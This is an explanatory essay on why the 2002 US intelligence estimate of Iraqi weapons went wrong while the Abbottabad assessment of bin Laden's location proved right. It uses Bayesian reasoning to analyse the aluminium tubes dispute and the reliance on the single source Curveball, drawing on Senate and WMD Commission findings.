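# Why abundant evidence can produce confident wrong intelligence assessments: Iraq's weapons and the Abbottabad compound compared

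## The two assessments, and how evidence should change a belief

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded five months later, and its search teams found no stocks of such weapons and no such programme. In late 2010 analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was probably living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, in northern Pakistan, and he was. Michael Morell, who was the CIA's second in command by then, worked on both questions. Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence* quotes him telling the journalist Mark Bowden, whose book on the hunt for bin Laden came out in 2012, that the case for weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in Iraq "wasn't just stronger — it was much stronger"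 than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

According to a CIA review of his memoir, *The Great War of Our Time* (2015), Morell took part in the analyses that preceded the invasion of Iraq, oversaw the agency's support for Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations about Iraqi weapons, and admits that the estimates were wrong. That experience seems to have shaped his view of Abbottabad. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, a study of how the president's advisers expressed their odds, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) write that Iraq had made Morell cautious about extrapolating from partial information. He put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent.

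Luck might explain why the strong case about Iraq's weapons proved false and the weak case about the Abbottabad compound proved true, since good evidence sometimes misleads and two cases are a small sample. Or the Iraq case might only have looked strong, because the agencies had a great deal of material but little of it helped distinguish a country with hidden weapons from one without them. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of what makes evidence strong.

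### Iraq, October 2002

The Iraq assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The White House released parts of it in July 2003, and Congressman Peter King put them into the Congressional Record (King 2003, *Key Judgments*). The agencies stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They put the chemical stock at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year, but conceded in the same sentence that they had little specific information about it. They also judged that Iraq was making mustard gas and nerve agents again, had mobile plants for producing biological agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

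A short list near the end sorted some of the judgements by confidence. The "high" group included the claims that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and that the agencies were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. The "moderate" group included the claim that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The WMD Commission (2005), in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report, takes "moderate confidence" to cover the whole judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But the "high" group also included a statement that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

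Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme. The Department of Energy accepted that it was, but doubted the main evidence for it, a consignment of aluminium tubes. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. No agency dissented in the declassified judgements from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

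After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched for the weapons. Senator Carl Levin said at an October 2004 hearing that the group had some 1,750 staff and had visited 1,200 suspect sites (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). The ISG found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, and no biological weapons stocks or mobile production plants. It judged that Iraq had unilaterally destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions but no credible sign of new production.

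The WMD Commission wrote of the headline judgements that "these assessments were all wrong", though it allowed that the agencies had been right about missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit. The agencies had also read Saddam Hussein's ambitions fairly well. The British Iraq Inquiry later summarised findings that he wanted to recreate his weapons capability once sanctions ended. The analysts were wrong about the state of his stocks and factories at the time.

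### Abbottabad, 2010 to 2011

Much of the public record on Abbottabad consists of what participants said after they knew the outcome. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, Morell recalled that in November or December 2010 the analysts told President Obama there was a "high probability" that a man they believed to be bin Laden's courier was harbouring him in the compound. The case was circumstantial. No source had reported seeing bin Laden there, and the CIA told the president so. The following spring, officials' estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. US special operations troops raided the compound at the start of May 2011 and found and killed bin Laden.

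### From raw reports to an estimate

The assessments that reach a president are several steps removed from the original reports. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes these steps. Each day, software searches the agencies' databases and compiles a reading file for each analyst from human source reports, intercepted communications, satellite images and diplomatic cables. The analyst drafts an assessment from this material over time, and managers edit it. The manager who approves the final text has often not read the raw reports, particularly if the analyst is senior and well established.

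An NIE adds more steps. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for these estimates, oversees a draft. Experts from the agencies then meet to argue over the wording, and an agency that cannot accept a passage may write a dissenting footnote. Outside experts usually comment, and finally the heads of the agencies approve the text. The officers in charge told the committee that they would ideally like about three months for the process.

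The Iraq estimate took less than three weeks. Senators had asked for it in September 2002, so that Congress would have it while debating whether to authorise war. Work was under way by 12 September, and a draft circulated on the 23rd. The agencies' analysts spent one day on it together on the 25th, and the agency heads approved it on 1 October. To save time the drafters began with language from existing papers, and they skipped the outside review. The council's vice chairman later defended skipping it, saying outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody held a different view. Someone reading the finished estimate could see what the agencies had concluded, but would have found it much harder to tell how many separate sources supported a sentence and how good they were.

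Five official inquiries reviewed the material. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read more than 20,000 pages on Iraqi weapons and interviewed over 160 people. They tried to ignore the post-war discoveries and assess only whether the reporting had supported the judgements, leaving the question of accuracy until the ISG had finished. They concluded that most of the major judgements overstated the reporting or had no support in it. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in March 2005 and could compare the estimate with what the searchers had found. In Britain, Lord Butler reviewed British intelligence on such weapons in 2004, and Sir John Chilcot's much longer Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016. Philip Flood reported on the Australian agencies in 2004. Both American inquiries looked for signs that political pressure had changed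 the analysts' judgements and found none. The WMD Commission also rejected bad luck as an explanation and blamed poor collection, poor checking of sources and analysis that relied on assumptions.

### Likelihood and confidence

An outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the analysis that preceded it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence remarked that meticulous analysts can be completely wrong and careless ones completely right. Outcomes are an especially poor guide when the judgment is a probability. Morell's estimate of 60 per cent left a 40 per cent chance that somebody else lived in the compound, so finding bin Laden there does not by itself show that 95 per cent would have been a better estimate on the evidence available at the time.

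Analysts use two easily confused scales for what they believe. Likelihood is how probable an analyst thinks a claim is. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain it with a bet. Suppose you can win a prize either if a claim turns out to be true or if you draw a red marble from an urn that holds 30 red and 70 black. If you prefer the urn, you think the claim is at most 30 per cent likely. Your likelihood is the share of red marbles at which you no longer care which bet you take. Two honest people can give different figures because likelihood describes a person's belief, not the claim itself.

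Confidence is how solid the basis of that figure is. If a coin has come up heads in half of a thousand tosses, you would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. You would also give 50 per cent to the claim that the parliament of a country you know nothing about has an even number of seats. Another hundred tosses would hardly change the first estimate, but checking a reference book would change the second to 0 or 100. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to express confidence as how much an estimate might shift with more information, because that helps an official decide whether to act now or wait. American analysts usually give a vaguer label of low, medium or high, based on the scope and quality of their information, and in conversation people confuse the label with the likelihood. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence in 2011, spoke of the Abbottabad odds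 themselves as percentages of confidence.

The Iraq estimate had the same problem in writing. It listed "Iraq possesses proscribed chemical and biological weapons and missiles" under high confidence but gave no likelihood. A reader could not tell whether the agencies thought this 75 or 99 per cent likely, and the plain verb "possesses" suggested the higher figure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that the estimate presented what analysts thought as though they knew it. Morell told CBS News that the CIA now attaches a confidence level to almost every judgement, and called this a lesson of Iraq. This is probably a good habit, but it does not prevent agencies from stating high confidence in weakly supported claims, as they did in the 2002 estimate, which already gave confidence levels for its main claims.

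### Bayes' rule

How far should a new piece of evidence move a likelihood? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A likelihood of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, or even odds, and 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

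posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. (The name is unfortunate here, because the ratio is a property of the evidence and not a likelihood in the analysts' sense.)

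Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a claim is true. A report that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false has a ratio of 4. It moves the odds to 4 to 1 and raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 80 per cent. A report that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 50 per cent. A ratio of one quarter lowers it from 50 to 20 per cent.

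Evidence is diagnostic, a term from medicine, when its ratio is far from 1 in either direction. A doctor would expect influenza to cause a fever, but a fever does not help distinguish influenza from another infection that also causes one. It would be quite informative if the alternative were a sprained ankle. Evidence can therefore fit a claim perfectly and still provide no support for it. An analyst who asks only whether a finding is consistent with the claim has considered only the numerator of the ratio, and cannot tell how strong the evidence is without also asking how well it fits the rival explanations.

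The prior also matters. If two people receive the same report, with a ratio of 4, the one who began at 10 per cent should end at about 31 and the one who began at 90 should end at about 97, and both will have used the report correctly. Morell gave Bowden much the same explanation for the spread of opinion about Abbottabad. In a remark that Friedman and Zeckhauser reproduce, he said that everyone had the same intelligence and that the differences depended "more on your past experience."

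The analysts' past experience with Iraq all suggested that it still had weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had never fully accounted for his old stocks. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that he still had weapons, but criticised analysts for letting it harden into a presumption, until they in effect wanted proof that Iraq did not have them. Under the rule, someone who starts at 99 per cent needs contrary evidence with a ratio of 1 to 99 just to reach even odds, and ordinary intelligence reports are seldom that strong.

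The numbers are still judgements, and careful analysts may disagree about the likelihood ratio for, say, a satellite photograph. The rule only determines how the judgements must fit together.

### Many reports, little information

The ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent. In intelligence work, that means roughly that their errors have no common cause, so a mistake in one report does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example with two analysts who both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain state will attack its neighbour within the year. One learns that the state is secretly importing huge quantities of arms, and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises, and raises it to 40. It would be wrong to conclude that the chance of war lies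 between 30 and 40 per cent, because neither analyst has yet used what the other knows. Friedman and Zeckhauser give no combined figure, but it can be calculated by multiplying the ratios. The first analyst's change implies a ratio of about 8 for the arms imports, and the second's implies a ratio of about 13 for the exercises. If the two items are independent, somebody who knows both should put the chance of war at 84 per cent.

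Modest evidence can legitimately add up to a strong conclusion this way when the pieces are independent, but the same arithmetic goes badly wrong when they are not. Suppose an informant whose word has a ratio of 4 tells a story that reaches an analyst in ten reports. If the later reports only repeat the first, each has a ratio of 1 once the analyst has read the first, so an analyst who began at even odds should still put the probability at 80 per cent. An analyst who treats the ten reports as independent will multiply ten 4s together and arrive at odds of more than a million to one. If the informant made the story up, each further report makes that analyst more confident of something false.

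No one at the CIA was doing this sum on paper, but a reader can make the same mistake by feeling more certain each time a claim is repeated. The WMD Commission saw this happening in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. It wrote that a "daily drumbeat" of items on one topic gives an impression of confirmation even when all of them come from one source.

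The number of reports or pages is therefore a bad measure of how much anyone knows. When the Senate inquiry began in June 2003, the agencies handed over nineteen volumes, about 15,000 pages, of assessments and source reports on Iraq. That autumn the committee's staff asked for any material that contradicted the agencies' conclusions. The agencies replied that they were working on the request and had found six more volumes of supporting material. The WMD Commission, which had access to all the documents behind the estimate's judgements on Iraqi weapons, called the intelligence supporting the critical judgements thin.

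## The aluminium tubes: evidence that fitted two explanations

Most of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme came from one attempted purchase. As late as December 2000, US agencies thought Iraq had taken no major steps towards restarting the programme. In March 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* treats this discovery as the critical moment in the assessment. Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes. That June, authorities abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000, which gave analysts samples to measure and test.

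The aluminium tubes were solid evidence compared with most reporting on Iraq. They existed, Iraq clearly wanted them, and United Nations sanctions barred it from importing them for any purpose. The agencies disagreed about what Iraq wanted them for. The CIA thought Iraq would use them to enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for small artillery rockets.

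### A rotor and a rocket body

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas in a hollow cylinder, the rotor, so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine raises the share only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes the gas through thousands of them. A good rotor is wide enough to let the gas flow, with walls thin enough that it can spin without straining its bearings. It also has to be strong and finely balanced, because it runs at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute for years.

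A rocket body operates under less demanding conditions than a centrifuge rotor. It must hold the pressure of solid propellant burning briefly inside it without weighing too much, and it must fit the launcher. Iraq already had such a rocket, the 81 mm Nasser 81, which its engineers had copied from the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected the measurements compared in the table. The Zippe and Beams rotors are old designs by Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams, and the "oil centrifuge" is an early machine Iraq built before the 1991 Gulf War.

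| Tube | Length | Outer diameter | Inner diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought from 2001 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Nasser 81 rocket tubes, declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 mm | 76.2 mm | 74.2 mm | 1 mm | 2000-series aluminium |
| Beams rotor | about 900 mm | 76.2 mm | 69.85 mm | 3.175 mm | duralumin |
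| Iraq's oil centrifuge rotor | 651 mm | 96 mm | 84 mm | 6 mm | duralumin |

The NIE contained a chart much like this one. A CIA centrifuge analyst had first prepared the NIE's version, which compared the tubes with the three centrifuge designs but left out the rocket. It also gave the Zippe rotor a wall of up to about 2.8 mm, although Zippe himself had told Energy Department analysts that his walls were no thicker than 1 mm.

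### Who concluded what

The CIA quickly took a position, writing on 10 April 2001 that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Energy Department replied that the tubes could be for centrifuge rotors but were more likely for a conventional weapon, though it could not yet name one that fitted. By 9 May it had found one, the Nasser 81 rocket. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had seen more than 66,000 of the rocket's tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996.

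The CIA then produced at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, none of them added to the agency's two earlier claims, that the tubes matched Zippe's design and that their specifications were higher than any known conventional weapon required. Most of the papers went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere had no chance to object. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002, about a year and a half after it began.

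In the NIE, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the eavesdropping agency and the satellite imagery agency all sided with the CIA. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. In a dissent quoted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq*, the bureau cited the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and the buyers' unusual carelessness about secrecy. The IAEA also thought the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges. After its inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn, they found 13,000 finished rockets and a working production line, and the IAEA concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

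### What "could be used for centrifuges" is worth

Every agency agreed that Iraq could make rotors out of the tubes if it modified them. When the CIA told policymakers about the dispute, it added that all the agencies agreed on this. The WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and DIA to think that the tubes supplied the missing evidence of a revived programme.

Hypothetical numbers show how little the consensus that the tubes could be used in centrifuges should have changed an analyst's view. Suppose that if Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the probability that they would be usable in centrifuges was 99 per cent. If Iraq wanted them for rockets, they should have been just as usable, because the Nasser 81 rocket already used this alloy in this size. Allowing for some doubt, suppose that probability was 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 99 divided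 by 90, or 1.1, so an analyst who began at even odds should raise the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges from 50 to 52 per cent.

The exact match with the rocket is much more informative. If Iraq was restocking its rocket factory, it would very probably order the same tube as before, say 90 per cent of the time. A centrifuge engineer with a free choice would hardly ever match the rocket's alloy, diameter, wall thickness and length. The engineer might copy them deliberately, as CIA analysts suspected when they called the rockets a cover story, so 10 per cent is a generous estimate of the chance of a match if the tubes were for centrifuges. The match is therefore nine times as likely if they were for rockets. An analyst who began at 50 per cent for centrifuges should have dropped to 10 per cent, and one who began at 80 per cent should have dropped to about 31 per cent.

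A defender of the CIA could dispute the 10 per cent figure. The agency's analysts argued that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design, and that the only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help used thick aluminium rotors. Before 1991 Iraq had also pursued an outdated enrichment method that few expected, so inefficiency alone did not rule a design out. The Energy Department answered that Iraq's oil centrifuge had shaken badly, leaked and never run near its target speed, and that nobody had enriched uranium in quantity with a Beams machine. The department expected Iraq to return to the carbon-fibre design that German engineers had brought, for which Iraq had a full set of drawings.

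At the meeting on the NIE, Energy analysts asked which design the CIA thought Iraq would use. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate. Leaving the design open made the centrifuge explanation easier to defend than it should have been. The tubes had nearly the inner diameter of one design and roughly the length and wall thickness of another, so an analyst who didn't have to choose between them could count both resemblances as evidence for centrifuges.

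### A mistaken opinion about rockets

The CIA did consider rockets, and it relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the part of the US Army that is the intelligence agencies' authority on conventional ground weapons. NGIC's analysts judged that the tubes' walls were too thick for rocket bodies and their tolerances tighter than rockets needed. In September 2002 they called use in rockets "highly unlikely".

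NGIC's analysts had missed facts that they could have looked up. The two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. American, Russian and Swiss rockets use the same alloy as the tubes, and NGIC later acknowledged in writing to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that light rockets of this type typically use it.

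This one error was enough to reverse the conclusion. The chance that a centrifuge programme would order exactly these tubes is still 10 per cent, but an analyst who believes NGIC will put the chance for a rocket programme very low, at say 2 per cent. The evidence then favours centrifuges by 5 to 1, which raises the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges from 50 per cent to 83 per cent. With the correct facts about the rocket, it falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The CIA's reasoning was therefore less foolish than the matching measurements alone make it look, but it depended heavily on an opinion that nobody had checked.

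NGIC's opinion also looked like independent confirmation, and the WMD Commission reports that it made CIA analysts more confident in their own view. But NGIC's Iraq analyst had read none of the Energy Department's papers and knew their argument only through the CIA and DIA, which strongly disagreed with it. In mid-September 2002 the CIA gave a team of outside contractors its own material, including NGIC's analysis. The team discussed the data with no other agency and reported a day later that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets. The CIA, DIA, NGIC and the contractors all agreed, but they shared a single mistake about the rockets.

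The specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that uses tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, would have exposed the mistake. A CIA officer suggested obtaining them, but in early September 2002 the agency declined, saying it did not need the information because it had judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. This reasoning assumed the answer to the question the specifications would have helped settle. The CIA's centrifuge analyst gave the Senate committee a different account, saying he had twice tried to get information on the Medusa from the foreign government concerned and had received none. Both accounts may be true. The CIA and DIA did not have the specifications until well after the invasion.

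### The spin tests, the tolerances and the price

The CIA also tried to settle the question by testing the tubes. Before the NIE, a contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, which the drafters presented as a rough sign that it could work as a rotor. After further tests in January 2003, the CIA reported that a tube had run at 90,000, about the working speed of a Zippe centrifuge of that width. Its first report described five tests, four of which had failed or stopped early. A corrected version in May disclosed 31 tests. A tube reached 90,000 without visible damage in only one of them, and it ran for 65 minutes, not the two hours first reported.

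Energy Department analysts objected that a rotor must withstand speeds about 20 per cent above its working speed and run for years. One compared the test to running a car's engine briefly at 6,500 revolutions a minute, which does not prove that the car could cross the country that way. A more basic problem was that all the agencies already accepted, from engineering calculations, that the alloy was strong enough, so a successful test would have been almost no evidence of what Iraq wanted the tubes for. When Senate staff asked why the CIA had not consulted the Energy Department, the centrifuge analyst said that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

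The number of centrifuges Iraq would have needed was more telling. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which assessed the tubes as rotors at the CIA's request, found that they would work, but poorly. Iraq's pre-war prototype had four to five times the enriching capacity, and with rotors this narrow Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. (The Senate committee gives an Energy Department figure of 12,000 to 16,000.) Only Russia and a European consortium were known to run more than 10,000 centrifuges. One Energy analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". There were also no reports of Iraq trying to buy the end caps and bearings that it would have needed by the tens of thousands.

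Both sides cited the size of the order as evidence. The Energy Department thought 60,000 tubes were too many for centrifuges, but the CIA replied that Iraq habitually over-ordered because so many of the goods it received were defective. NGIC thought 60,000 were too few for rockets, since an army at war could fire that many in under a week. Its analyst did not know that Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996. At the known production rate of about 50 rockets a day, 60,000 tubes would have been enough for six years of production.

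The best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was the precision Iraq demanded. American rocket engineers told the Senate committee that the tubes would make good rockets but that the tolerances, the permitted deviations from the stated dimensions, were needlessly tight. The tolerances were also odd for centrifuges. They were around 0.1 mm, while the Energy Department would have expected closer to 0.01 mm for a rotor that Iraq meant to use as delivered. If Iraq instead planned to machine the walls down to 1 mm, it would have been paying for precision that the machining would remove.

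The price of the tubes turned out to be ordinary. The NIE cited Iraq's agreement to pay up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of a special national project. An Energy Department analyst then asked an American manufacturer for a quote on similar tubes, without the tight tolerances, and got $19.27. Most reports put Iraq's negotiated price at only $15 or $16.

Iraq's secrecy also fitted both explanations. Iraq bought through front companies in other countries, and its agent tried to recover the seized tubes by claiming they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon, according to a passage quoted in National Review. But sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes for rockets too, so it had reason to lie whichever use it intended. The drafters also counted Iraq's pressure tests on the tubes as support for centrifuges, because the stress resembled that in a spinning rotor. Engineers routinely pressure-test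 rocket casings, and the Energy Department knew of nobody who tested rotors that way.

### Facts that sat awkwardly with rockets

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group could question the Iraqis who had ordered the tubes. *Nuclear*, the volume of its report on Iraq's nuclear programme, concluded that rockets were the best explanation, but some of the evidence did not fit that explanation neatly. Older Iraqi drawings allowed looser tolerances than those that had alarmed the CIA. Even the original Italian rocket allowed the outer diameter to vary by 0.4 mm, compared with 0.1 mm for the new tubes. In late 2002 Iraq began making its own, less precise tubes, and rockets built from them passed their flight tests. Yet Iraq kept trying to buy the high-precision version abroad while the purchase was attracting dangerous attention. Iraq had also wrongly claimed in a letter to the IAEA that the old rocket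 tubes met the new standard.

The Iraq Survey Group attributed the tubes' strict specifications mostly to bureaucratic pressures. In 2000 a committee trying to improve the rocket's poor accuracy decided that the weight of a tube should vary by no more than 30 grams. According to one report, its members tightened some specifications mainly to look effective. They were afraid of Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the head of Iraq's military industries. The lead production engineer demanded a wall twice as uniform as the rocket needed, so that inspectors would not reject the finished tubes and leave him liable for the cost. The requirement for a protective coating, which some CIA analysts had linked to centrifuges, came from a study of why earlier tubes had corroded in outdoor storage.

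Much of this comes from officials who had reason to deny a nuclear purpose and who contradicted each other on details. The stronger evidence is that the searchers found no work on an 81 mm rotor, and that Iraq already owned 500 tons of thicker 7075 aluminium shafts from which it could have made wider, better rotors. The former head of the centrifuge programme said he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to resize the design. Still, the awkward facts are a reason why analysts before the war should not have been 99 per cent sure that the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission said only that an even-handed reading should have made rockets the more likely use, and it found it harder to judge whether the tubes suited centrifuges than whether they suited rockets.

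### The other signs of a nuclear programme

The Energy Department rejected the main evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents.

These items were weak, and several, like the tubes, fitted a second explanation. Centrifuges can use magnets and balancing machines, but so can many other industries, and the reporting on the magnets linked them to Iraq's missiles. The NIE stated that many staff at the planned magnet plant had worked on centrifuges before 1991. They had actually worked on a different enrichment method that used large magnets, so they had an obvious reason to be there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found compelling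 evidence that Iraq had kept its nuclear experts employed and in practice, but they had moved to the sites in question before 1998, and nothing showed that their work had recently increased. As evidence that Saddam had given the atomic energy commission new responsibilities, the drafters cited a televised speech in which he had praised work on medicines.

Other officials could not follow the Energy Department's logic, and one former senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that it had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst at the NIE meetings denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The list of agencies in favour was misleading because they disagreed about the evidence. The CIA thought the tubes compelling, while the Energy Department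 thought they were for rockets and relied on the remaining evidence, which senior officials elsewhere doubted was sufficient. Only the State Department's bureau took both sets of doubts seriously, and it found at most a limited effort.

### The drones

Most of the agencies made a similar inference about Iraq's small unmanned aircraft, judging that they were probably for delivering biological agents. Air Force intelligence disagreed. It thought the newest drone's small size suggested it was for reconnaissance, though it accepted that the aircraft could carry chemical or biological agents. The WMD Commission lists the majority's judgement among those that proved wrong. A drone's ability to carry a biological agent is weak evidence of a plan to use one, because a reconnaissance drone has much the same ability. Spraying equipment, or flights to test it, would have been better evidence, since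 a reconnaissance unit has no use for either.

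## Curveball: about a hundred reports from one source

The aluminium tubes were physical objects that analysts could measure, but the case that Iraq was making biological weapons depended mostly on the word of one man. The CIA did not question him until a year after the invasion.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who presented himself as a gifted chemical engineer, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) uses declassified documents and officials' memoirs to reconstruct what followed. Al-Janabi told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was producing germ weapons in mobile plants. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. The BND would not let them question him, saying he refused to speak to Americans. It sent its own accounts of the interviews to the DIA, which turned them into almost 100 reports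 between January 2000 and September 2001. He had spoken in Arabic and English, the Germans had translated his words into German, and the DIA translated the German into English. The CIA's analysts worked from the DIA's translation.

Curveball said that Iraq had begun moving production into vehicles in 1995 to evade United Nations inspectors, and that one plant had been working since 1997. He also said he was at the site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The analysts found his account believable because the technical detail was good and because they expected Saddam Hussein to hide plants from inspectors.

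### From "could have" to "has"

The WMD Commission traced the agencies' wording from year to year in *Case Study*. In the late 1990s the agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons, and in 1999 they wrote that it was probably still working to develop and produce biological agents. They raised their estimate of the threat after Curveball's first reports. In December 2000 they were still careful, writing that credible reporting "from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it.

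By October 2001 that caution had gone. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. A few days later the NIE stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

Iraq's dual-use factories and its failure to account for old stocks contributed to this change, but the reports of mobile plants were decisive, and nearly all of them came from Curveball. Readers of the NIE could not have known this, because its drafters attributed the reports to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". They apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but an official without a background in intelligence would have taken the phrase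 to mean that he was reliable.

### What a hundred reports can prove

Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, but ten copies of one such report would raise them only to 2 to 1.

Curveball's reports were not copies, because he kept adding details. But their errors had an obvious common cause, which was Curveball. It helps to put his honesty into the calculation directly. Let r be the probability that he is truthful, meaning that he knows whether the plants exist and reports it correctly. Otherwise he is a fabricator, who will describe the plants whether they exist or not. If the plants exist, an honest man and a fabricator will both describe them, so the probability of hearing the story is 1. If they do not exist, only a fabricator will describe them, so the probability is 1 − r. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

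likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the ratio is 5 no matter how many reports the source gives, because the formula does not include that number.

| Probability that the source is truthful (r) | Highest possible ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 0.8 | 5 | 83 per cent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91 per cent |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95 per cent |
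| 0.99 | 100 | 99 per cent |

An analyst who starts at even odds can justify 99 per cent confidence on one man's word only if already about 99 per cent sure that the man is reliable.

This slightly understates the value of long interviews, because a liar who talks for two years has more chances to slip up. Suppose the analysts check a set of details that an honest source would get right 90 per cent of the time and a fabricator only 45 per cent. If the source passes, r rises from 0.8 to about 0.89 and the ratio from 5 to 9. The ratio rises because fabricators often fail the check. Another hundred reports that a fabricator could have produced as easily as an honest source would leave the ratio at 5.

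The DIA's human intelligence service, which circulated the reports, made no attempt to check Curveball. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information then the source was validated. The analysts believed Curveball largely because his story agreed with earlier intelligence and with what they already thought about Iraq. It is reasonable to trust a source more when he says something likely, but an analyst who does so cannot then treat the story as strong new evidence for the belief that made it seem likely.

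### Three more sources, with one report each

When the agencies wrote the NIE, they thought three other people had confirmed Curveball's account. Each had provided a single report on mobile plants.

One, another asylum seeker, said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological agents. He took this back in October 2003. The DIA never explained why he had changed his story, and it never corrected or recalled the report.

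Another source came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after his first interview, in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged he was making things up, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember which report was his. In July they began using it again. It went into the NIE and then into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to check the speech but did not realise that the passage came from this source.

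The last source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The published version of the commission's report omits most of the material about him.

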